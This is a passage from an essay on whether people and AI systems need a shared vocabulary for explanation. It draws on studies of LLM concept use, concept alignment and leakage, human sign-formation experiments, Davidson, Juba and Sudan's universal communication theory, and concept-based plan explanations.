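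*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, argues that the doubling inflates the results. The post halves the figures for all three tasks, which seems to be a mistake, because Mancoridis and colleagues say they scaled only the classification figures. Its better objection is that the study has no human baseline. Students memorise definitions they can't apply, and nobody measured how many people who can define "Pareto optimality" can also construct an example of it. Mancoridis and colleagues answer with examples of errors that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make, but these examples don't show how often people who can define a concept fail to apply it. The study is good evidence that a correct definition from these models is a poor guide to how they will use the word, but much weaker evidence that people differ from the models in this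 respect.

They also tried a stricter keystone, which required some correct classifications as well as the definition. This improved the models' later performance only modestly. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten further questions correctly. A model that is right 90% of the time would do that only about 35% of the time.

In a further test that bears more closely on explanation, Mancoridis and colleagues asked a model for an example (or a non-example) of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the result was an example. With the doubling again removed, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%. An explainee can learn an explainer's unusual concept if it is stable, as people learn what a particular friend means by "soon", but not if the explainer applies the word one way when speaking and another way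 when judging.

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. Research from 2026 still finds gaps between knowing a concept and using it, but their size varies widely. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model was 99.4% accurate at recognising mental states but 27.5% accurate on questions that required applying this knowledge. On another benchmark the gap was at most 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, a Qwen model was better at applying the knowledge than at recognising mental states for one kind of question. Some of the lost accuracy was recoverable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible reasons for such gaps: the model lacks the ability, has it but doesn't use it unprompted, or has the right internal representation without any connection to what it does. Models perform better when prompted to think about other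 people's beliefs before acting, which favours the second reason.

The definitions themselves may be less secure than 94.2% suggests. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tests whether models detect definitions that have been tampered with. One altered definition, of a style of interaction that resembles human dialogue, lacked the phrase "between the user and the system" but still sounded plausible enough to be accepted. In 78 cases, two models that reason at length before answering both accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected. Sometimes they filled in the missing part while reasoning instead of noticing its absence. Explainees eager to make sense of what they hear probably do the same.

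Models can also differ from people in what they associate with a word. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeats, with 21 language models, experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts. The models mentioned internal states less often than people do and abstract properties more often. Their answers correlated well with one another's but poorly with people's, and larger models were no closer to people. The models matched people better when they rated concepts instead of listing properties, so the difference depends partly on the task.

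### Matching names to variables

Mancoridis and colleagues could only question their models from outside. An explainer that can see a machine's internal variables can try to attach a person's words to them directly. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, by Emanuele Marconato, Andrea Passerini and Stefano Teso, gives a formal condition for when this works. Suppose a person has a knob for each of her concepts and a screen that displays the machine's variables. If she turns the knob for colour and can see which variable responds, and how, she can name that variable "colour". Marconato and colleagues call this name transfer.

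The machine's variables are aligned with her concepts if each variable M that she is supposed to understand has the form

M = μ(G, N)

where G is one of her concepts, N is random noise and μ is a rule that satisfies two conditions:

- **D1.** M depends on G alone. As long as G stays fixed, M doesn't change, even if somebody forces her other concepts to change.
- **D2.** M is monotonic in G. As G increases, M either always rises or always falls, on average over the noise.

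The changes in D1 have to be forced, because concepts are often correlated in ordinary data. If red mushroom caps are usually pointed, a variable that tracks only shape will seem to track colour too.

Suppose the forager describes caps by colour, from 0 (white) to 4 (deep red), and by shape, from 0 (flat) to 4 (pointed). The network has one variable that depends only on shape and another that depends only on colour. The table shows three ways the colour variable might behave.

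| Redness of the cap | Steady | Shuffled | Folded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (white) | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 (pink) | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 (deep red) | 40 | 2 | 4 |

D1 holds in all three columns, since making the cap flatter or more pointed never alters the colour variable. D2 holds only in the "steady" column. Suppose the variable is shuffled, and the explainer tells the forager that the network output "poisonous" because its colour variable was at its highest. She will picture a deep red cap, but the variable is highest for pink ones. If the variable is folded, its highest value could mean white or deep red, and she can't tell which from the variable alone.

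Researchers often treat D1 alone, under the name "disentanglement", as a sign that a network's variables are interpretable. The example illustrates why Marconato and colleagues consider D1 alone insufficient. The forager has the right name for the variable but still can't tell from its value what the mushroom looks like.

D2 is stricter than necessary in some cases and doesn't fit others. With only five values, the forager could memorise the "shuffled" column and decode it perfectly. Many concepts also have no natural order, such as hues, which form a circle, or tree species like oak, ash and birch. For such cases, Marconato and colleagues let several variables together represent one group of concepts. They replace monotonicity with the requirement that the rule be reversible and simple enough for the person to anticipate its effects. They admit that no formula determines what a person finds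 simple, and suggest finding out through user studies.

### When a variable carries more than its name

A variable can match its label on every test and still contain other information. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of a small white shape, called a sprite, on a black background. An experimenter trains a network to extract the sprite's shape and size, using correct labels for both and pictures in which the sprite is always in the centre. The experimenter then freezes the network, moves the sprites towards the edges, and tries to predict from the "shape" and "size" variables alone whether a sprite is nearer the top right or the bottom left corner. Shape and size are unrelated to position, so the predictions should be no better than chance. If they are better, the variables also contain information about position, a problem called concept leakage.

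Marconato and colleagues measure leakage by comparing the best predictor that sees the variables with the best one that doesn't:

leakage = max E[log q(y | m)] − max E[log r(y)]

Here y is the label to be predicted (the corner), m is the set of supposedly understandable variables, q and r are the probabilities that the two predictors assign to the label, and E is an average over the pictures. If both corners are equally common, the predictor that receives no input assigns each a probability of 1/2 and scores −1 bit. If the other predictor gives one corner in each picture a probability of 0.8, and that corner is correct 80% of the time, it scores about −0.72 bits, so the leakage is about 0.28 bits. Leakage is provably zero if the variables carry no information about the irrelevant features, as with aligned variables.

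For the forager, leakage would mean that the variable called "white gills" also responded slightly to the nameless texture. She could check hundreds of photographs and find the variable high for white gills and low for brown ones. But the network might be using that slight response to texture, and then "because the gills are white" would be wrong. It would be wrong even if the explainer and the forager meant exactly the same thing by "white gills", because the mismatch is between the word and the network. The network's accuracy on the labels doesn't reveal the leak, so somebody has to test for it by varying the texture while keeping the gills the same.

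Marconato and colleagues don't claim that alignment guarantees a successful explanation, since people can still be distracted or overloaded. Alignment is also separate from faithfulness, which is whether an explanation correctly reflects what the network did. An explanation can also mislead when the person and the machine differ on how concepts affect one another. People know that heating metal changes its colour, but a machine may have variables that match "temperature" and "colour" in every picture without any link between them in its model of the world. Someone who asks it what would happen if the metal were hotter will get a different answer from the one her understanding of the words leads her to expect.

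They also don't think that perfect alignment is necessary. They argue that small differences in meaning rarely disrupt communication, citing Marti and colleagues, although that study measured how much people's concepts differ, not whether they communicated successfully. They point out too that only the concepts in the explanation have to match. If a system explains its judgments about whether apples are ripe, the user needs to share its concept of "red" but not of "blue".

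### How much agreement an explanation needs

Two parties can therefore share a word well enough for one explanation and not for another. It depends on how often they would apply the word differently in the cases where the explainee will use the explanation, and on which mistakes would result. Suppose the explainer counts cream-coloured gills as white and the forager doesn't. The difference is harmless if no mushroom in her woods has cream gills. But if a poisonous one does, she may hear "poisonous because the gills are white", look at a cream-gilled mushroom, and eat it. If instead she counted cream as white and the explainer didn't, she would at worst pass up a mushroom that was safe to eat.

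People can mean different things by the same word without having to settle the difference until a practical decision depends on it, as often happens in legal disputes. Marti and colleagues mention an 1893 case in which the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a tomato was a fruit or a vegetable for tax purposes. The court chose "vegetable", reasoning that the law should follow the word's ordinary meaning rather than its botanical one.

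Small disagreements about how to apply words also add up. If two people apply each of five words the same way 95% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all five only about 77% of the time. A long explanation in familiar words can therefore be less reliable than a short one.

Marti and colleagues cite William Labov's 1973 finding that people disagree more about whether an object is a cup or a bowl when it isn't a typical example of either. People tend to ask for an explanation when a case surprises them, and unusual cases are where the two parties are most likely to mean different things by the words in the answer.

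The cases that matter can even change during a conversation. *What Do You Mean?* (Habibi, Ha and colleagues, 2025) studied 36 people talking to conversational agents about the meaning of everyday words. In one scripted scenario, the participant had to suggest a good activity for a friend's last day in San Francisco. The agent first linked "good" to "thrilling", and later mentioned that the friend loved baking and that a local bakery was offering a class. The researchers found that participants revised what they meant by a word in response to the agent's suggestions, especially once it had described a social situation. They designed the script to make the situation conflict with the earlier meaning, so the result doesn't show how often people revise their meanings without such a conflict.

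The forager can check whether she and the explainer agree by sorting a few dozen mushrooms from her own woods, including the ones she finds hardest to classify. A developer who wants to know how the network will treat species it has never seen has no such set of cases to check. She needs her concepts to match the explainer's much more closely, and agreement on familiar mushrooms is only weak evidence that they do.

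## Whether the vocabulary must exist before the explanation

People who lack a word for something often make one up as they talk. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs studied how people do this in *Referring as a collaborative process* (1986), using tangrams, abstract figures built from a few flat geometric pieces.

Two students sat on opposite sides of a screen, each with the same twelve figures. One, the director, had the figures in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange his in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time.

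One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms out in front, but by the end needed to say only "the ice skater". Across the pairs, directors used about 41 words per figure in the first round and about 8 in the sixth.

Being able to interrupt helped the matchers. In a 1989 follow-up by Michael Schober and Clark, other people listened to such conversations and arranged the figures themselves. These listeners heard every word but made more mistakes than the matchers. Only the matchers could ask about a description they didn't understand before the director moved on.

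By the last round, "the ice skater" was a shared symbol for a figure that had no agreed name at the start. This refutes the strongest version of the claim, that both parties must have every symbol before they begin. But the pair made the name from English words they both already knew. The name also only had to pick out one of the twelve figures that each student had on the table, whereas a forager who has to recognise a nameless texture in the woods has no short list to choose from.

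### Building signs without a language

In a 2005 experiment, Bruno Galantucci prevented pairs of people from communicating in English. The two people in each pair sat in separate places and played a video game in which each moved a character around a small set of virtual rooms. They had to end up in the same room, but neither could see where the other was. They could send each other marks with a pen and pad, but the pad recorded only the pen's sideways movement while the trace drifted steadily down the screen, so letters, numerals and drawings all came out as squiggles.

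Most pairs soon had signs for the rooms anyway. Some based their signs on the pictures on the rooms' floors, and others on the rooms' positions. The players could see after each attempt whether they had met, so they could keep the squiggles that worked and drop the others.

Thom Scott-Phillips, Simon Kirby and Graham Ritchie removed even the pad in a 2009 experiment. Each player moved a figure around a box of four coloured squares, and the pair scored if both finished on the same colour. Each could see the other's movements but not the colours in the other's box. Players could send messages only by moving, so the partner had to realise that a movement was a message and not just travel. Several pairs never managed this. The pairs that succeeded usually began by settling on a favourite colour. A player who had no square of that colour would then move oddly, and the partner would work out that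 something was wrong.

Feedback also affects what the signs look like. Simon Garrod and colleagues (2007) had people repeatedly draw concepts such as "parliament" or "Robert De Niro" for a partner to identify. Over time, the drawings became simpler when the two could interact and more elaborate when the person drawing got no response.

Together these experiments are good evidence that two people can create a shared vocabulary where they had none, but weaker evidence about explanation. The signs stood for rooms, colours, or items on a list that both players knew, and nobody used them to tell a partner why something had happened. The players were also adults who already spoke a language, so they knew what a sign was and expected a partner to be looking for one.

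Language models have been slower than Clark's students to shorten their descriptions. Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi's *Talk Less, Interact Better* (2024) tested several models that handle both pictures and text on a repeated picture-naming game much like the tangram task. Some of the models could follow a partner's descriptions as these got shorter. But they didn't shorten their own unless the researchers prompted them heavily, and then only some did. Hua, Evan Wang and Artzi (2025) trained models on examples of people forming such conventions, and the models got significantly better at forming them. The earlier failure may therefore have been due more to the models' training than to a limit on their abilities. Current models may also do better without special training.

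Models can settle on a common name under simpler conditions. In an experiment by Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025), language-model agents met in pairs, each chose a name from a fixed list, and they scored if the names matched. Whole groups converged on one name, although each agent had a record of only its own recent meetings. However, the researchers supplied the names, and there were no different things for the names to tell apart, so agreeing on a name did not require a shared concept.

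### Explaining as a joint activity

In the tangram task, the director and the matcher both worked on the description until it was good enough. Some researchers in explainable AI think all everyday explaining works like this, and call it co-construction. On their account, the explainer keeps estimating what the explainee understands from her questions, her face and what she does next, and compares this with what she needs to understand. He then helps her do slightly more than she could manage alone, and withdraws the help once she no longer needs it.

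What needs explaining can change during an explanation. Suppose an algorithm recommends an unusual training course to a job seeker. At first she may want a justification so that she can challenge the recommendation. After hearing a little about the profession, she may instead want to know what to do next. No designer could have fixed the right explanation in advance, because the job seeker herself didn't yet know what she would ask.

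On this account, people also learn from earlier explanations what to expect about who will ask, who will answer, and when the explanation is over. These expectations give even strangers a rough plan to follow.

In a 2004 study by Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych, directors told builders how to assemble Lego models. Pairs who could not monitor each other, because the builder worked from recorded instructions, made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. But the study tested instructions, and there is little comparable evidence about which kinds of help work in explanations.

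Co-construction makes a complete vocabulary less necessary at the start, because the parties can discover which words they lack and fill the gaps. They still need a way to respond to each other. If the explainer can't tell whether the forager looks puzzled or satisfied, watching her face won't help him. People can usually read each other's faces and tone, but software often can't. A network that outputs only "poisonous" or "edible" also gives the forager almost nothing to react to.

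### Davidson on malapropisms

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986) that communication doesn't depend on conventions learned in advance. His title comes from Mrs Malaprop, a character in Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. Her hearers understand her, although nobody taught them that "epitaphs" means epithets.

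Davidson calls a way of assigning meanings to a speaker's words a "theory". The hearer's *prior theory* is how he is prepared to interpret the speaker before she opens her mouth. His *passing theory* is how he does interpret her on this occasion. In the prior theory, "epitaphs" means inscriptions on tombs. When the sentence makes no sense that way, he adjusts, and in his passing theory "epitaphs" means epithets. The speaker has a passing theory too, namely the one she means him to use. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

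1. Communication succeeds if the speaker and the hearer share a passing theory.
2. A passing theory fits one speaker on one occasion, so nobody can have learned it beforehand.
3. People do have prior theories beforehand, but they needn't share them.
4. So nothing that communication requires people to share is something they had to learn in advance.

Davidson concluded that "there is no such thing as a language" if a language is the shared, previously learned system that many philosophers and linguists have taken it to be.

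Michael Dummett replied to Davidson that a malapropism is a mistake, and can be one only if there is a common language whose rules the speaker means to follow. Mrs Malaprop would presumably be embarrassed if somebody corrected her. Davidson can grant this and still point out that her hearers understood her before anyone corrected her. Marga Reimer, in a 2004 reply, argued that conventional meaning is needed to explain why speakers choose the words they do. Mrs Malaprop says "epitaphs" because she thinks that is the ordinary word for epithets. This seems right about the speaker's choice, but it leaves open whether she and her hearers need the same conventions.

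Davidson's examples change only a word or two at a time, which is the main problem with using his argument against the need for a shared vocabulary. A hearer of "a nice derangement of epitaphs" recovers "arrangement" because it sounds like "derangement" and because "a nice" and "of" mean what they usually do. If every word were strange to him, he would have no familiar meanings to adjust. Davidson says the hearer reaches his passing theory "by wit, luck, and wisdom from a private vocabulary and grammar", but that private vocabulary needs to overlap a good deal with the speaker's. The argument is convincing that people can do without any particular shared word, but it doesn't show that they can do without all of them at once.

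### Communicating with no common language

The computer scientists Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan (2008) asked in *Universal semantic communication i* whether two intelligent beings can communicate meaningfully without any common language or background. They had set out the argument a year earlier, in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (Juba and Sudan, 2007), with a story about Alice, an extraterrestrial who sends a radio message to a human called Bob.

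Juba and Sudan ask what Bob wants from his conversation with Alice and whether he can get it. They think that requiring him to end up with the correct translation of her messages asks too much. Suppose Bob has a perfect dictionary, except that it swaps "left" with "right" and "clockwise" with "counter-clockwise". Unless something outside the conversation reveals the swap, he and Alice could talk for years and everything would make sense to both of them.

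In the first setting, Bob wants the answer to a yes-or-no question that is too hard for his own computer, such as whether a file contains a virus. Alice can answer such questions, but Bob doesn't know how to ask her one or how to read her reply. Alice is *helpful* if some efficient program could get the right answers from her, whatever messages she has already exchanged. This definition excludes an Alice who secretly tosses a coin before each answer and gives the wrong answer if it lands heads. Someone who could see the coin would learn a lot from her, but Bob has no way to see it.

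Bob's strategy is to try everything:

1. He lists all the programs that could possibly serve as a way of talking to Alice.
2. He picks a program from the list, uses it to put his question, and treats whatever comes back as an answer.
3. He tests the answer by using the same program to ask follow-up questions.
4. If the answer passes, he accepts it. If it fails, he moves on to the next program.

Some programs never finish, so he gives each one a little time at first and comes back to it later with more. Since Alice is helpful, at least one program on the list works, and he eventually reaches it. The wrong programs take up time but are very unlikely to leave him with a false answer, because the test almost always rejects false answers.

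Bob's strategy depends on a test that computer scientists call an interactive proof. A questioner with little computing power checks a claim made by a far more powerful party by asking questions that would almost certainly expose a false claim. Such proofs exist for exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE, which a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the question. Juba and Sudan prove that Bob's strategy works for the hardest problems in this class. They also prove that no strategy works for problems outside it, because any strategy Bob adopts will fail with some helpful Alice who speaks a suitably disguised language.

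Interactive proofs were designed for situations in which Bob understands Alice perfectly but doesn't trust her. He can then use only what he can check, and the same is true when he trusts her but doesn't understand her.

In a second setting, closer to ordinary life, Alice is no more powerful than Bob but has some useful experience, and she solves only some of the problems he gives her. To adapt the idea to a familiar puzzle, suppose Bob wants to solve sudokus. He needs one translator that turns a sudoku into a message for Alice and another that turns her reply into a filled-in grid. He can check any grid by looking for repeated digits, so he can test pairs of translators and keep one that produces correct grids reasonably often, without knowing what Alice thinks she is doing.

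### Goals, referees and sensing

Most conversations aren't about hard computational problems. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011) extend the result to goals in general. They call Bob the user and Alice the server, and add an environment in which both of them act. A goal is a rule that an imaginary referee, who watches the environment, uses to decide whether the interaction has succeeded. For example, if the user wants to print a document but doesn't know the printer's format, the referee looks at what comes out of the printer.

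The user doesn't hear the referee's verdict, so he needs his own way to judge progress. Goldreich and colleagues call this a sensing function, which outputs 1 if things seem to be going well and 0 if they don't. It must be *safe*, which means it turns to 0, perhaps after a delay, whenever the user is making no progress. It must also be *viable*, which means it stays at 1 with a suitable server. Both conditions are needed because a function that always outputs 0 is safe but useless, and one that always outputs 1 would never signal that he should change his approach.

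Loosely, the main theorem is that trial and error is enough. For any goal and any class of servers, if each server has a user strategy that achieves the goal with it, and that strategy comes with a safe sensing function that stays positive throughout, then a single universal strategy achieves the goal with every server in the class. The universal strategy tries one way of communicating after another and abandons each when the sensing function turns to 0. For example, if anyone can use the printer, then a user who can tell whether it is printing properly can use it too.

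For goals that the user must achieve in one go, Goldreich and colleagues also prove the converse, that no universal strategy exists without sensing. For goals that go on indefinitely, such as printing one document after another, a universal strategy can sometimes exist without it. Some early failures are acceptable in that case, and the user doesn't have to know when he has found the right format.

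The theorem is a serious problem for the claim that two parties must share symbols before they can communicate. Bob starts without any symbol whose meaning he and Alice agree on, and only later ends up with a working interpreter, which one could call a shared dictionary.

### What it costs to start from nothing

Working through a list of programs can take a very long time. Suppose that a printer prints a page only if the request begins with a secret code of k binary digits, and otherwise does nothing. Bob can see whether a page comes out, so his sensing is perfect. He knows how to do everything except start the request. If k is 3, there are eight codes, from 000 to 111, and he finds the right one after 4.5 attempts on average. In general the average is

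(2ᵏ + 1)/2

so each extra digit roughly doubles the work. At one attempt per second, trying every code takes about 17 minutes for 10 digits, 12 days for 20 digits and 35,000 years for 40 digits. Somebody who knew the 40-digit code could tell it to Bob in less than a minute.

Juba and Sudan use passwords like this one to prove that no cleverer strategy avoids the long search in general. As long as Bob has codes left to try, the printer may be one that responds only to a code he hasn't tried, because such a printer would have behaved the same way so far. For hard computational questions, they show that Bob's running time must grow exponentially with the length of the shortest program that works with Alice. This assumes, as most computer scientists believe, that he couldn't answer the questions quickly by himself. Goldreich and colleagues therefore don't recommend building their universal strategies.

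A better-ordered list helps. A user who is fairly sure of the printer's format can try that one first, and loses little if he is wrong. Juba and Sudan (2011), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, turn this into a measure of how well two parties suit each other. The server's designer has some idea of which users it will meet and how they will behave, which they write as a probability distribution Q over ways of communicating. The user has his own distribution P. The agreement between the two is

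α(P, Q) = Σ min{P(ω), Q(ω)}

where the sum runs over every way of communicating ω. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

In the printer example, the designer expects every user to begin with the same 40-digit code, so Q gives that code probability 1, and α is the probability that Bob gives it. If he thinks all codes are equally likely, α is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. But the code may not be meant to keep anyone out. Real PostScript printers expect files to begin with "%!PS-Adobe", which is an obvious opening to anyone who knows about printers, even though it looks like a password to an outsider. If Bob gives that opening a probability of 1%, α rises to 0.01, and he needs about 100 random guesses on average.

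Juba and Sudan prove that, for their computational goals, the user's time grows only as a polynomial in 1/α, as long as the server works quickly with the users its designer had in mind. The beliefs don't have to match closely. A user torn between two theories about the server can give each half his probability, which slows him down only by a constant factor. Designers can also help by making servers that work with many kinds of user. A laptop's USB port, for example, detects whether someone has plugged in a printer or a memory stick and responds accordingly.

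They suggest that compatible beliefs explain why human conversation usually works and sometimes doesn't. This is their opinion, and they don't measure α for people. The idea fits the tangram experiment. A director who says "ice skater" is relying on the matcher to see the same resemblance, and two students at the same university are likely to.

### Reaching the goal without learning the language

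The theorems guarantee that Bob reaches his goal, but not that he knows what Alice means. Juba and Sudan state that solving a hard problem with her help doesn't show that he has learned her language. He may have found a program that works for this problem and fails for the next, or one that swaps "left" and "right" in a conversation where direction never matters.

They also suggest a way for Bob to get closer to Alice's meaning. He sends her a function f that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and asks her to choose a random number x, send him f(x), and then send x. He can then check that the two match. Since finding an x to fit a given f(x) would be too hard, Alice must have started with x and computed f(x) from it. So she understood at least the part of the message that told her to compute f. But this is evidence about only one instruction, and most other things she might say would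 need a new test.

An explainee often wants more than Bob does. If the forager only wants to predict the network's next output, she is in his position. She could treat the explainer's strange signals as advice, try out interpretations, and keep the one that best predicts what the network does with new photographs. She might become very good at this without knowing which feature of the cap the signals referred to. But if she wants to know *why* the network output "poisonous", predicting its outputs for similar photographs may not be enough, since several interpretations could predict equally well while giving different reasons.

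Checking an interpretation can also be too dangerous. A forager who wants to know whether a mushroom is safe could in principle test her interpretation of an explanation by eating the mushroom, but a mistake could kill her. Knowing the words beforehand therefore matters much more to her than to someone who can check an interpretation by printing another page.

### What has to be in place first

Even Alice and Bob start with a shared medium. They write zeros and ones on the same tape, take turns, and know when the other has finished. Juba and Sudan admit that these assumptions could be questioned for messages between planets, and hope to eventually do without them. People can fail at this stage too, like the pairs who never noticed that a movement was a message. In Achille and Soatto's account, dictionaries also emerge only among agents that share a medium.

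The parties also need feedback that the receiver can understand. Galantucci's players could see whether they had met, and Bob can check a filled-in sudoku. If all feedback had to arrive in Alice's language, Bob would need to interpret it before he could use it to find the right interpretation. He avoids this circularity because he can recognise success by himself. The forager can also recognise success at some goals, such as sorting a basket of mushrooms the way the network does, if somebody shows her the network's outputs.

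The explainer and explainee also need a common way of generalising, at least if the explanation is to finish in a reasonable time. In 1960 the mathematician Hans Freudenthal published Lincos, a language for radio messages to other planets. He thought it could convey mathematics, physics and even simple stories to any sufficiently humanlike recipient. Juba and Sudan object that "humanlike" includes some strong assumptions, such as that lists of examples can convey every concept of interest. A recipient who found different patterns natural could receive the whole message and draw different conclusions from it.

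The lesson with the forty mushroom caps relies on the same assumption. The twenty caps marked T share the texture, but they might also be the ones photographed before noon. The forager probably doesn't consider the time of day, and neither does a human teacher when choosing the photographs. If the explainer is a program that chooses them by some regularity in the pixels, the forager may well learn the wrong concept from correctly labelled examples. Gold's learner would eventually find the right one if the labelled examples kept coming, but the forager has only forty.

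Bob's exhaustive search needs much less such agreement because it eventually reaches every program. People can try only a few interpretations before they lose patience, so they have to start with good guesses. A shared vocabulary gives them good guesses with little effort, since two people who already use many words alike have presumably generalised alike in the past. The forager and the explainer can do without any particular word if they have enough else in common, but the less they share at the start, the more examples and corrections they will need.

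## Explaining a model in words people already have

Few users of an AI system have the patience to work out a common language with it from scratch. It is usually easier to have the system explain itself in words they already know. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) argues that AI systems that work with people need to be able to do this, whether or not they reason with symbols themselves.

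Kambhampati and colleagues consider two alternatives. People could learn to read a system's internal representations, which the researchers think would be a poor way for us to design our own future. Or the two sides could exchange raw data, such as pictures and videos. Highlighting part of a photograph may be enough to explain why a system classified it as it did. But if a robot takes one route through a building and its owner wants to know why it didn't take another, she would have to watch recordings of both routes and guess which of the many differences mattered. The researchers think this demands too much of people, and suggest that people may have developed language to avoid it.

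The symbols must also be ones users already understand. A machine may develop its own symbols because they make its computations more efficient, but Kambhampati and colleagues see little reason to expect these to match human concepts.

This claim is about what suits people, and it is weaker than Achille and Soatto's claim that explaining requires a shared dictionary. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that people and machines can also communicate through pictures, videos and demonstrations, and want a symbolic interface as well. Someone could agree with all of this and still think explanation is possible without symbols. The argument is also no reason for two machines to use words with each other, because it depends on the limits of human attention. The paper proposes a research programme, so it doesn't measure how much harder raw data is to follow than symbols.

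To build such an interface, designers have to collect the words, connect them to what the system represents, and detect when the words aren't enough. Connecting them can be simple if the people and the system already handle the same items. Hess and Paz (2017), in *Defining a Lingua Franca to Open the Black Box*, describe a program that recommends science projects to schoolchildren after asking 26 questions about their interests. The program represents each project, which a person sees as a set of instructions, as a list of 78 numbers that record how earlier users answered. Hess and Paz defined "aeronautical engineer" as the set of projects that involve such an engineer's work, and pooled the numbers for those projects. The program could then rank professions for a child the same way it ranked projects. These rankings correlated at 0.60 with rankings based on users' responses to the careers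 themselves, so the definitions were rough but informative.

For everyday words, Kambhampati and colleagues would rely on detectors trained on pictures that many people have labelled, because they think people mostly agree on how to use such words. But Marti and colleagues' results suggest that people agree less than they assume.

### Explaining a plan with the user's concepts

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for systems that share no such list of items with their users. In one test, which used the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the system plans a route to a key that includes jumping over a skull and has a total cost of 20. The user asks why the character doesn't walk left through the skull or attack it instead. Walking into the skull is fatal, and attacking it, a move the researchers added to the game, has a very high cost.

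The system can simulate the user's plan and detect that it fails or costs more. The difficulty is putting the reason into words. The user first supplies concepts, such as "on a ladder" or "next to the skull", and the researchers collect examples of game states in which each one is present or absent. They use these to train a classifier for each concept, a program that detects whether the concept is present in a new state. They also add the negation of every concept. To explain why an action failed, the system then works by elimination:

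1. It lists every concept that was absent when the action failed.
2. It makes random moves to reach other states near the two plans, and tries the action there.
3. Whenever the action works, it crosses out every listed concept that is absent from that state, since the action evidently doesn't require it.
4. It offers a surviving concept as the explanation.

Suppose walking left fails in a state where "no skull on the left", "holding the key" and "on a ladder" are all false. If walking left works in a second state without the key, and in a third without a ladder, only "no skull on the left" remains as a possible explanation. The system then reports that the move failed because that condition was false.

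If the user's plan works but costs more than the system's own plan, the system looks for the lowest cost of each action when certain concepts are present. For example, it might find that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500. That alone is more than the cost of its own plan, so it can give this as the reason. It starts with one concept per action and adds more only if needed.

Classifiers make mistakes, and a single mistake in step 3 can eliminate the right answer. This happened with some of the less accurate classifiers, and sometimes left no concepts at all. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore give each concept a probability and drop it only when this falls below 1%. If the classifier is perfect, then each time the action works with the concept present, the probability rises to

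q / (q + p(1 − q))

where q is the previous probability that the action requires the concept, and p is how often the concept is present in general. Starting from q = 0.5, a concept that is present in 20% of states rises to 0.83 after one success. One that is present in 90% of states rises only to 0.53, because it would probably have been there anyway. With an imperfect classifier, the calculation also takes account of its error rate.

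In every test, the method found the concept the researchers expected. But it assigned common conditions like "no skull on the left" a probability of only about 0.5, and chose them because no alternatives remained.

### When the user's vocabulary is too small

If the system rules out every concept, it reports that the vocabulary is too small. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that it could then highlight the part of the screen that mattered, ask the user for a word for it, and test the new word like the others. They didn't try this. Kambhampati and colleagues add that users of a system with superhuman abilities may have no suitable word, in which case the system would have to teach them one.

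The opposite error is harder to notice. Suppose a door in a game opens only while a hidden timer is running, and in every state the system samples, the timer runs only when the player is holding a torch. If the user has a word for the torch but not for the timer, the system doesn't eliminate "holding the torch" and reports it as the reason. Sreedharan and colleagues have a similar worry, that explanations built from the user's own concepts could easily confirm what she already believes. Their probabilities help only if the sample includes states in which the door opens without the torch.

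Collecting the words also caused some trouble. The researchers asked 13 students to play one of two versions of *Sokoban*, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes, and list the concepts that seemed relevant. Although the game consists of little more than walls, boxes and coloured squares, the researchers discarded four of the concepts because they couldn't understand the students' descriptions.

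Sreedharan and colleagues then tested the explanations on other students. In the first study, 19 out of 20 preferred an explanation that named the missing condition to one that only pointed out the failed action. For explanations of cost, the number who preferred the version with concepts is 16 out of 20 in the main results but 14 in the appendix, which would not be statistically significant by the usual standard.

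In the second study, students played a version of *Sokoban* in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing the box. After a failed push, one group read which condition was missing. The other group saw a saliency map, which highlights the areas that most affect a trained program's choices. The highlighted area included the switch. The 23 students who read the condition averaged 44 seconds to finish, and the 25 who saw the map averaged 134.

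This supports Kambhampati and colleagues' claim that raw data is harder for people to use, at least for this kind of picture. But the sentence stated the rule the students needed, while students given the map had to guess it. The study also measured how well they learned the game, not whether they understood why a planner made its choice. And the concepts came from other students, so the results don't show that an explanation has to use the explainee's own list of concepts rather than ordinary English.

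Researchers had already used human concepts in a similar way with image classifiers. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors. To find out whether stripes matter when a network outputs "zebra", a researcher collects pictures of stripes and random pictures, and finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that best separates the two. She then calculates whether moving a zebra photograph's numbers slightly in that direction would raise the score for "zebra". Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first estimate a set of named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and compute their output only from those estimates. A person can correct an estimate and see how the output changes, although the estimates may also contain information that their names don't describe, a problem called concept leakage. With either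 method somebody has to choose the concepts, and if they leave out the mushroom's texture, the explanation can't include it.

### Words a language model is ready to say

Researchers have less need to collect concepts when they study language models, because the models already have a large vocabulary of tokens that researchers can look for all at once. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), by Gurnee and colleagues, describes a way to do this for several of Anthropic's Claude models.

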